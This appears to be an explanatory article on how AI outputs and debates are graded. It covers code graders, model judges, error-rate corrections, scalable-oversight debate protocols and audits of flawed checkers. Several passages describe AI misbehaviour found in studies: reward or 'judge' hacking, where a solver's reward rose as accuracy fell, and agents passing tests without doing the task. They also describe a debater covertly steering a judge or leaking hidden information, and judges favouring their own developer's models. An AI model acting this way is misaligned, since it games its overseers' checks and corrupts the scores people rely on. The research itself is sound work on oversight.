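# Code or Model Judges: Scoring AI Debates and Evaluations, and Conflicts of Interest in Model Grading

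## What graders are and how a debate gets a score

An AI evaluation tests an AI system by giving it a task and scoring what it produces. The grader is the part of the evaluation that assigns the score. Developers use the scores to compare versions of a model, and benchmark operators use them to rank models from different companies. Graders are also used in training, where the score becomes the reward that a model learns to increase, so a flaw in the grader can affect the model itself as well as its ranking.

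*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide from Anthropic, sorts graders into code, model and human. A code grader is software that applies a fixed rule. It may compare an answer with an expected string, run a program against unit tests (which give the program an input and check its output), or look something up in a database. A model judge is a language model, such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, prompted to score an output or choose between outputs. A human grader, often an expert in the subject, reads the output and marks it.

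Code is fast and cheap, and it returns the same verdict every time, but its rules cover only what their author foresaw. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a grading service that the company is now winding down, describes a string check that returns 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. The check is case-sensitive, so "paris" scores 0 against "Paris". The service also offers more lenient checks and lets users combine them. In one example, a model has to output a name and an email address. The address must match exactly, but a near miss on the name earns partial credit. The final score is the average of the two, so a wrong address caps it at 0.5. Code applies these rules consistently, but a person first has to decide that a misspelt name deserves partial credit and a misspelt address does not.

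Model judges can grade free-form answers that no fixed rule anticipates, but they cost more than code and can give different verdicts on the same output. Human grading remains the standard for checking model judges, but it takes too much time and money for most large evaluations. Anthropic recommends using code where possible, models where necessary, and people sparingly, as a check on the other graders. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives similar advice on behalf of nine countries and the European Union in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It says a model judge suits items whose answers a program cannot verify, provided that evaluators compare its verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. It also warns that automation draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily, even when that is only a proxy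 for what they wanted to measure.

### Outcome and transcript

Many current evaluations test agents, which are AI systems that use tools and act over many steps. Graders can check an agent's transcript, which records what it wrote and did, or its outcome, which is the state of the world or the test environment when it stops. Anthropic illustrates the difference with an agent that books flights. The transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked" while the airline's database holds no reservation. A code grader that queries the database catches this error, but a model judge that reads only the transcript may well miss it and pass the agent.

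Transcripts still matter because the database doesn't record everything evaluators care about. For a customer-service agent, they might check whether the ticket is resolved, whether the agent took fewer than ten turns, and whether its tone was appropriate. Code can check the ticket from the outcome and count the turns from the transcript, but judging tone requires a model or a person. Some outcomes, such as essays, also can't be graded with a database query. So the choice between code and a model doesn't depend only on whether an outcome or a transcript is being graded.

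An outcome check also depends on a proper definition of success. In a flight-booking task from a benchmark of simulated customer service, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's author had planned for, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

### Three ways to ask a model for a verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the name "LLM-as-a-judge" to the use of a language model as a grader. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) distinguishes three forms. The output being graded might be, for example, an agent's reply to a customer who wants a refund.

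With a direct score, the judge reads the reply and gives it a number, such as 7 out of 10. In a pairwise comparison, it reads two replies to the same customer and picks the better one or declares a tie. With a rubric, it marks each criterion on a list, such as "the reply explains clearly what will happen next", as met or not met. Software then adds up the marks, sometimes with weights.

Pairwise comparison doesn't require anyone to define what a score of 7 means, but the number of pairs to judge grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and 100 models make 4,950. Direct scoring needs only one judgment per output, but Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to miss small differences and to shift more than comparisons do when the evaluator changes judges. A rubric takes more work to write, but it lets readers inspect the grading line by line. HealthBench,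 a benchmark for medical chat assistants, has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 test cases, including negative criteria that subtract points when the assistant meets them.

Code can check some rubric criteria without a model. One example is "Use no commas," which Pombal and colleagues took from an instruction-following benchmark. They gave such criteria to model judges to see exactly where the judges went wrong by comparing their verdicts with the code's.

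### Counting a grader's mistakes

The code in that experiment supplied an answer key, which is a right answer or verdict fixed independently of the judge. An evaluator can use the key to sort each of the judge's verdicts into one of four categories. In the invented counts below, a judge has graded 100 answers, 80 of which are in fact right.

| | Judge passes it | Judge fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
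| Right by the answer key | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong by the answer key | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the key on 76 + 10 = 86 of the 100 answers. Its false negative rate, the share of right answers that it fails, is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it passes, is 10 out of 20, or 50%, so on wrong answers it does no better than a coin flip. Overall agreement is high despite this because few of the answers are wrong. A judge that passed everything would agree with the key 80% of the time.

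The two errors may not be equally harmful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that in training, a false positive teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false negative only withholds reward from a good answer.

A common way to discount lucky agreement is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

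κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Chance here means that the judge passes and fails answers at its usual rates without looking at them. In the table the judge passes 86% of answers and 80% are right, so by chance it would correctly pass an answer 0.86 × 0.80 = 68.8% of the time and correctly fail one 0.14 × 0.20 = 2.8% of the time. Together these give a chance agreement, p_e, of 0.716. With raw agreement also at 0.86, κ = (0.86 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716), or about 0.51. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Real judges show similar gaps between raw agreement and kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and the best by kappa, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51.

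Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the verdicts are the same. In *AdversaBench* (2026), a project that deliberately provokes models into failing, two judges agreed 87% of the time but had a kappa of −0.053. Each failed roughly nine answers in ten or more, so chance alone would have produced about 87% agreement. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. The measure in its title averages the judge's success rates on right and wrong answers, which for the table gives (95% + 50%) / 2 = 72.5%. The argument seems sound when there is an answer key, and the two error rates are then the most informative thing to report. Kappa is useful when there is no key and a judge can only be compared with another judge or a human rater. Even then, a high kappa shows only that two graders agree, and they may both be making the same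 mistake.

### Winning a debate and being right

All of this assumes that the grader can understand the output. A judge cannot grade a proof they cannot follow, and this problem grows as AI systems take on harder work. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising a system whose work is too hard for the supervisor to check.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which a judge names the winner. One side's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater proposes Alaska, the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, until the first debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The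 judge did not need to think of passports, because each debater had a reason to raise what the other left out. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others, though they also draw support from an analogy with complexity theory.

Debate was originally designed for a human judge, but many later experiments use a language model weaker than the debaters, to stand in for any supervisor less capable than the AI it oversees. Sometimes the experimenters assign the debaters opposite answers, and sometimes one AI writes a solution and another criticises it. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer unopposed.

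In an invented example, two debaters argue over whether 1,517 is a prime number. Debater A says it is, lists every prime up to 31, shows that none of them divides 1,517, and says that larger primes need no checking. Debater B says it isn't and offers 17 as a factor. A does the division and gets a remainder of 4, and B offers no better argument. The judge, a small language model, awards the debate to A. This verdict is the debaters' score, one win for A and one loss for B.

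A few lines of code now try each possible divisor and find that 1,517 is 37 times 41. B had the right answer but argued for it badly, and A won with a wrong answer. We can now score the judge as wrong on this case. In the table's terms, the error is a false positive, because the judge passed a wrong answer.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, distinguish a debater's win rate from the judge's accuracy. Win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks that debater's answer. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, they had the debaters swap sides and averaged the results. Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the right answer, so computing it requires an answer key, which win rate does not. A high win rate does not imply high accuracy. In their consultancy runs, the consultant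 argued once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, so a consultant that won every time would leave the judge right exactly half the time.

The distinction matters in training because training rewards winning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model solve mathematics problems and another criticise the solutions. A weaker model, acting as judge, then voted eight times on whether the solver should win. If six votes went to the solver, it earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Code also compared the solver's final answer with a reference answer, but in the debate runs the researchers used that comparison only to check whether the judge's votes still tracked the truth. When they trained a solver with no critic, its reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through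 Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call this kind of failure judge hacking, meaning that an AI wins a verdict by exploiting the judge's errors.

These experiments are somewhat artificial, since anyone who has the answer key doesn't need the debate. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that with a key available, one would train on it directly. Researchers choose checkable questions to measure how well the judge performs, and hope the results carry over to questions without a key. Elasky and colleagues, who worked on programming and logic puzzles, call that transfer a hypothesis.

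*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) gives examples of both sorts of question. It is easy to establish who should win a debate over the solution to a set of algebraic equations, or a game of Go treated as a debate about whose strategy is better. A debate about which restaurant to visit, or which of two immigration policies does more good, leaves room for a compelling lie. Such a debate still produces a winner, and a win rate if the debaters meet often enough, but code has no reference answer to check the verdict against.

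Code can still check parts of such a debate. Khan and colleagues let their debaters quote from a story that the judge could not see, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations. The judge still had to decide whether a quotation supported the argument built on it, because a string match cannot establish that.

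Anyone choosing a grader therefore has to decide when to use code and consider what its rule will miss. Where code can't decide the result, they have to judge how far to trust a model, which may be wrong more often in one direction than the other. They also have to consider what changes when the model's maker has a stake in the result. A company that supplies the model grading its own products against a rival's has a conflict of interest, whether or not the scores turn out biased. Some evidence supports the concern about bias. Pombal and colleagues found that many judges wrongly passed their own failed outputs more often than those of unrelated models, even on criteria that code could check.

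## Theoretical arguments about when code can decide an outcome

Code can decide an outcome by itself if someone can write down the success criterion in advance, the program has access to the evidence, and meeting the written criterion means the task has been done. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

For some tasks, no one can write down a grading criterion beforehand. Zheng and colleagues turned to model judges because most MT-Bench questions are open-ended and have no reference answer, which makes a rule-based grader extremely hard to devise. Older programs that score a text by its overlap with a reference text don't work there either. Research reports are also hard to grade by rule, because a market scan and a scientific paper call for different standards of "comprehensive", and experts may disagree about whether either one meets them. Anthropic suggests asking whether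 two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Two experts would agree on a company's third-quarter revenue, so code can grade that question by exact match.

Even when the criterion is clear, a program can't decide an outcome if it can't access the evidence. WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, checks the site's own records to confirm that an order exists, because a confirmation page doesn't prove that it does. A grader that could read only the page couldn't confirm the order, even with the same criterion.

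The hardest thing to establish is that an agent that passes the test has done the task. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent has to fix a login system that lets people in without a password. Two of the tests check that the system now rejects an empty password and a missing one. An agent that made the system reject every password would pass both. Adding a test with a valid password would catch this, but other gaps would probably remain. A test can also be stricter than the task, for instance by requiring certain tool calls in a certain order. Agents regularly find valid solutions that the test's author didn't think of, so Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced instead of the steps it took.

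In these failures, the score lacks validity, meaning it doesn't measure what the evaluator meant to measure. Reliability means only that the same input gets the same score. Code guarantees only reliability, and only in a stable test environment, since leftover files or a shortage of memory can change a result. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of reproducing published research, partly because the grader required "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". Rerunning a code grader doesn't average out such an error, because it rejects the same answer every time. The score rose to 95% after fixes to the grading and the tasks and a move to a less restrictive setup. But anyone can read a code grader's rule, find the mistake and correct it, which is much harder with a model judge.

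### A refund, split between code and a judge

Many tasks partly meet the conditions. Anthropic sketches an evaluation in which a support agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. The checks divide as follows.

| What the evaluator wants to know | Where the evidence is | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Did the refund go through? | Refund status in the database | Code |
| Was the amount within the limit of 100? | The agent's call to the refund tool | Code |
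| Did the agent verify the customer's identity? | Record of tool calls | Code |
| Did it finish within ten turns? | Transcript | Code |
| Did it explain the resolution clearly? | Its messages | Judge |
| Did it show empathy? | Its messages | Judge |
| Did its answer rest on the company's policy? | Its messages and the policy it looked up | Judge |

The code checks are sound but incomplete. An agent that refunds 100 for an item that cost 60 stays within the limit but refunds the wrong amount. If the database holds the price, one more line of code catches this. Whether code can also decide if the customer was entitled to a refund depends on how the company worded its policy. Code can compare dates if the policy allows returns within 30 days of delivery, but a person or a model has to look at the photographs if it covers goods that arrive "in poor condition".

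A rule that looks for the word "refund" and a payment date can't reliably test whether an explanation is clear, because a muddled message can contain both. A model judge is better suited to this test. Anthropic recommends grading each criterion in a separate call and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information.

The evaluator then has to combine the results. Requiring every check to pass makes sense when a kind message can't make up for a missing refund. Partial credit preserves more information, since an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Splitting the criteria between code and a judge also limits the effect of the judge's bias. If the judged criteria carry 30% of the score and bias inflates them by 10 percentage points, the total rises by 3 points.

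### The algebra of grader error

For the part that needs a judge, the judge's error rates determine how far the reported score will be from the truth. Let t be the true pass rate, the share of outputs that are in fact right. The judge passes most of the right outputs and some of the wrong ones, so

observed pass rate = (1 − false negative rate) × t + false positive rate × (1 − t)

The judge in the earlier table failed 5% of right answers and passed 50% of wrong ones, and 80% of the answers were right. The formula gives 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.86, which matches the 86 answers it passed. Solving for t recovers the true rate from the observed one:

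t = (observed pass rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

With the same numbers, this gives (0.86 − 0.50) / 0.45 = 0.80. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues proposed it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). In practice the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from a sample that people have labelled.

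Lee and colleagues also show that the raw score is too high for weak models, which give the judge many wrong answers to pass by mistake, and too low for strong ones. If a judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, the score switches from too high to too low at a true rate of 75% right answers. The same judge shrinks every gap between models, so a real difference of ten points shows up as six.

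Shrinking the gaps between scores doesn't change the models' ranking, as long as the judge does better than chance and has the same error rates for every model. But experiments have found that some judges are more lenient towards models from their own developer. For example, a judge might fail 5% of right answers from any model, but pass 10% of wrong answers from other developers' models and 15% from its own family.

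| | Model from the judge's family | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70% | 71% |
| Observed pass rate | 71.0% | 70.35% |
| Corrected with a 10% false positive rate for both | 71.8% | 71.0% |
| Corrected with each model's own rate | 70.0% | 71.0% |

The rival is one point better than the family model, but the judge scores it 0.65 points lower. An evaluator who measured the false positive rate on other developers' models and applied the 10% figure to both would still put the family model ahead. That correction widens the false lead from 0.65 points to 0.76, because it divides both scores by 0.85. To recover the true order, the evaluator has to use a separate rate for each model. In this example, slight leniency is enough to reverse the order, since any false positive rate above about 12.8% for the family model does so.

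Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, analyses the general case. The denominator of the correction, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. If the judge's error rates differ between two models and an evaluator corrects both models' scores with one shared set of rates, the bias grows in proportion to 1/J. In one of Fiedler's simulations, J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, and the comparison was less accurate with the shared correction than with the raw scores.

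Fiedler found the same problem in real data from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for answers from Google's Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In one comparison in the case study, the shared correction ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. When Google's own Gemma 4 was the judge, J was again lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen (0.18 against 0.53). Mistral Large, which comes from an unrelated company, had shown the same pattern, so the fact that Google made both Gemma models probably doesn't explain the difference. Unequal error rates can distort a ranking even without a conflict of interest.

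Researchers rely on shared rates in practice. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly identified 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the dissimilar ones. The study applied those rates to 65,704 pairs and lists the assumption that they stay constant as a limitation. That assumption is easier to accept when estimating one overall rate than when ranking two models whose scores differ by one point.

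### How much human labelling a judge can save

Estimating a judge's error rates separately for each model requires labelling a sample of that model's outputs by hand, which is the work the judge was supposed to save. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) study how much of this labelling a judge can replace, focusing on new models that may be better than the judge.

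Dorner and colleagues begin with an extreme case in which the judge's answers serve as the answer key. In an example with 100 yes-or-no questions, the judge gets 80 right, model A gets those 80 and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 and 10 more. A model loses a point when it is right and the judge is wrong, but gains one when both are wrong, because their answers match. A therefore scores 95 and B scores 90, although B is the better model. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking is completely reversed whenever every tested model gets right everything the judge gets right. Real models don't fit this condition so neatly, but the ranking of ten leading models on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, was still badly scrambled when Llama 3 70B supplied the answers with 79% accuracy.

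High agreement with human experts does not guarantee that a judge ranks models correctly. If an evaluator knows only that the judge agrees with the answer key on a share r of each model's outputs, the ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only if their true scores differ by more than 2 × (1 − r). At 85% agreement, the figure reported for MT-Bench, that gap is 30 percentage points.

An evaluator can remove the judge's bias by combining many of its cheap verdicts with a few human labels. The method averages the judge's verdicts over a large set of outputs, uses the small labelled set to estimate how far that average is off, and subtracts the difference. More verdicts make the average more precise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty in the estimate of the bias, which depends on the human labels. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, adding the verdicts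 can give at most the precision of 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as many human labels.

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem is that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no better than the model it grades. Such a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of two, so an evaluator who would have needed 1,000 labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one.

When nearly all of a model's answers are right, a judge can agree with the answer key most of the time and still be poor at identifying the wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right. A judge that passes every answer matches the key on 90 of them but saves the evaluator no labels. A judge that fails all ten wrong answers and ten of the right ones also matches the key on 90. Its verdicts are more useful, but the evaluator still needs about 56 labels for every 100 that would be needed without the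 judge.

The theorem assumes that scores are pass or fail, that the evaluator picks the outputs to label at random, and that the method is unbiased. "No better" means that the judge's rate of agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own pass rate. That comparison is fair only when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. For judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, the paper proves a similar limit, but only for the best-known correction method.

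In the paper's experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench with pass-or-fail verdicts, using a model judge reduced the number of human labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These models are old now, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used. When last year's best judge grades a new model that is at least as good, the evaluator still needs at least half the human labels it would need without the judge.

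The limit rises when the judge is clearly better than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes, the factor can reach four, and if it makes a tenth as many, twenty. A judge can be this much better than the newest models when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised grader. Code makes use of this easier checking on tasks with checkable answers. Debate is meant to make checking easier on tasks where it is otherwise hard.

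### Reducing a debate to one check

The theory of debate starts from the observation that two opponents who disagree about a large claim must also disagree about some part of it. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to split the count. She says 15 below 50, which is true, and 11 from 50 to 99, which is one too many. Bob disputes the upper half, and she has to split that count too. After at most seven rounds, the dispute has shrunk to a single number, such as 91, which Alice must claim is prime. The judge checks that her counts add up and that 7 divides 91. A range of a billion billion numbers would take about 60 rounds.

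Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with a reasonable amount of time can solve some problems alone. With one untrusted adviser, the judge can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. With two perfect debaters taking turns, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. They present it as an analogy for human judges and real AI systems.

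That assumption is a problem because an honest debater might need an impossible amount of computation to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can always win with a feasible amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest protocol, debater A writes out every step of a computation, B points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the judge has to read. For a computation built from a million elementary logical operations, it is about 23 bits, 20 to find the disputed operation and three to check it.

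The 2023 paper also addresses when code is not enough to decide an outcome. Earlier theorems about checking the work of a powerful but untrusted program apply only to tasks with a mathematically precise definition. They fail once the computation depends on human judgment, which has no source code to inspect. Having two debaters compete restores the guarantee that the work can be checked. In the paper's example, a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn must leave out those with clear methodological flaws. If debater A leaves out a study and debater B objects, A has to state how likely a human rater would be to call the study flawed, say 75%. The judge then asks raters, and A wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

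The number of human judgments in this protocol doesn't grow with the length of the review, but depends on how far small errors in individual judgments can shift the final answer. With the constants in the published protocol, even a computation that is fairly insensitive to such errors requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The theorem describes how the number of judgments grows, and anyone running such debates would have to use far fewer ratings and accept a weaker guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately and that a person with enough time could check the whole argument.

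Letting the debaters skip parts of the argument brings back another problem, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. Suppose A claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't, but nobody can find its factors. A divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. B knows that at least one of these ten claims is false but can't tell which. A program could have answered the original question directly, but the debate has replaced it with questions that neither side can answer.

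*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that B gives a probability for each of A's claims instead of having to find the flaw. A earns points only by picking a wrong probability and saying whether it is too high or too low. If just one of the ten ranges contains a factor, B can give each a 10% chance. A can't find the bad range either, so A will usually pick a range where B is off by only 0.1. If A uses the same trick in the next round, the error falls to 0.01, so a dishonest A gains very little.

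This also lets B defeat some correct arguments by doubting many of their steps a little. To win, an honest A needs an argument that small doubts can't overturn, a property the paper calls stability. A claim that most studies support a drug is stable if two-thirds of them do, because a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to upset it. A long argument in which every step must hold is less stable. When A has no stable argument, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. A July 2026 revision corrects the definition of stability, which had caused an error in the main theorem.

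In all of these protocols, only the last disagreement has to meet the conditions for using code, not the whole task. The 2025 paper describes a debate about a large software change. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value, the author traces through the code, and the argument narrows to whether the production system runs the version of a library that the documentation describes. The paper leaves that to a human judge, but a program could look up the version number. Code could also test whether 91 is prime, count the score of a finished game of Go, or check one step of a formal proof. It couldn't decide whether a study's flaw is serious or whether Bali makes a better holiday than Alaska, so a person, or a model standing in for one, has to judge those questions.

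Even a perfect final check settles only the point in dispute. It settles the original question only if every claim the debaters left unchallenged was true. In the earlier debate about 1,517, code could have confirmed that 17 is not a factor, and A would still have won with a wrong answer because B had challenged the wrong part of the claim. The theorems rule this out by assuming that the honest side plays well.

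### A correct verdict can still steer the judge

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that good play and a correct verdict are not enough, because a debater usually has several ways to win and can choose among them for its own purposes. In their example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, and chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance is the cause. The judge reaches the right verdict but may also form a belief about who is to blame, which nobody debated and the other debater had no reason to contest.

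Holland and colleagues prove a narrower result about the doubly-efficient protocol. The debater shifts each of its probability estimates slightly up or down according to a hidden fact. Each shift is too small for the opponent to challenge successfully, so the debater's chance of winning hardly changes, but over many steps the shifts reveal the fact to anyone who reads the transcript. The theorem shows that information leaks, but it doesn't show that a judge comes to believe anything false, which is the concern that motivates the paper. With the protocol's constants, the shifts that the paper proves safe for the debater are smaller than one part in 2,400, and shifts that small would take millions of steps to reveal much.

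The paper proposes letting the opponent challenge a series of estimates that all lean the same way, which catches smaller shifts but gives the judge more to check. It also mentions restricting who can read the transcript. That would be simplest where code does the final check, since a program that looks up a library version isn't influenced by anything else in the debate. A human judge, or a model judge whose written reasons are passed on to other readers, is more exposed to that influence.

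## Audits of answer checkers and software tests

To audit a code grader, researchers compare its verdicts with those of a more careful reader, usually an expert or a strong language model. They rarely recheck every verdict, so what they find depends on which ones they pick. Rechecking rejected work can reveal only correct work that the grader failed, so researchers must recheck accepted work to find wrong work that it passed. In early 2026, OpenAI and the research organisation METR examined the same benchmark of programming tasks. OpenAI looked at rejected work and found tests that were too strict, while METR looked at accepted work and found patches that passed the tests but weren't good enough to use.

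### Mathematical answer checkers

An answer checker is a code grader that extracts the final answer from a model's response and compares it with a reference answer. The simplest ones compare text. Others parse the formulas and try to work out whether they are equal. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on problems from four mathematical datasets, measuring them against GPT-4o's verdicts on whether each response matched the reference. On a sample of 1,000 responses, GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators, with a kappa of 0.93.

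The checkers marked 5% to 22% of a strong open model's correct answers wrong, depending on the checker and the dataset. The average was about 14% for the checker that relies mostly on matching text, and 7% or 8% for the two that parse formulas. In one case, the checker rejected 45° when the reference answer was π/4. In a problem about how many times the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross, the reference answer was C_n^4, the number of ways to choose four of the n corners, and the rejected answer was the same quantity written out, n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. On questions from a wider range of subjects, including physics and finance, the checkers rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers.

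The checkers' precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, was about 99% or higher. High precision does not guarantee a low false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that are accepted. If a checker accepts 100 answers and 99 are right, its precision is 99%, but if the model gave only ten wrong answers in all, its false positive rate is 10%.

Huang and colleagues also found that the checkers rejected correct answers more often when those answers came from stronger models. They attribute this to the hardest problems, which only strong models solve and whose answers are more complicated to write down. Code graders, too, can therefore have the unequal error rates that distort rankings.

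Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, report a higher figure. They had a DeepSeek model answer more than 250,000 problems four times each and collected 226,000 answers that a checker had rejected. Two language models reread these and agreed that 38.5% were right. A manual review of 200 of those answers found only one mistake. The abstract describes the 38.5% as a share of the model's responses, but it is a share of the rejected answers. If the rest of the roughly one million answers were right and passed, the false negative rate would be about 10%, in line with Huang and colleagues. The most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting, such as a missing space, and then differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

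Both of these audits used language models to identify the checkers' mistakes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so any rejection was an error. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. These rates show how much checkers differ, but not how often a checker wrongly rejects real answers, because models may use the troublesome forms more or less often than Xin did. One checker also accepted wrong answers. Its margin of error was proportional to the size of the answer, so it rejected 1,001 when the answer was 1,000 but accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000.

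Many of these errors come from a checker's settings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of Xin's rewrites. It also cites a finding that changing only how the answer is extracted can move a model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. A developer that picks its own checker and settings therefore has some control over its reported score, even without a model judge. Two companies' scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable if their checkers or settings differ.

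Evaluators can avoid most of these errors by asking questions with simpler answers. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), a strict checker made errors on about 8.7% of the responses it graded, mostly where the answer was compound or oddly written. On AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers, it made errors on 0.7%. In a sample of 400 responses, the checker passed no wrong answers.

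But restricting the form of the answer also changes what the benchmark measures. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) removed the options from multiple-choice questions whose answers were mathematical expressions. The score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1% to 62.9%, and that of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B fell from 69.3% to 55.6%. Some drop was likely, since deriving an expression is harder than recognising it. But in one case the researchers traced, Qwen3-235B had worked backwards from the options, and without them it made false assumptions and got the answer wrong. Multiple choice makes grading almost free of error but overstates how well models can derive such answers themselves.

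Even a perfect checker can misgrade answers when the reference answer is wrong. Gupta and Joshi report faulty reference solutions for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, an older programming benchmark, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database questions.

### Tests that fail working code

Software tests run a program instead of comparing its text with a reference, so in principle the result doesn't depend on how the program is written. SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the standard benchmark for AI coding agents, uses such tests to grade 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the description of a reported problem and the code from before the fix, but it doesn't see the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the agent has fixed the problem, and others check that the rest of the software still works.

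OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier version. It stopped reporting scores on the set in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. They found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required particular details of the code, and in 26 they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. The other seven had assorted faults.

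One task asks the agent to add support for type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds, to a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The tests import "get_annotation", a function that the original programmer created but the task description never mentions, so a solution that does the same work under another name fails immediately. In another task, the original programmer had fixed three separate problems with a mathematical function together. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three, so models often made the requested fix correctly and still failed.

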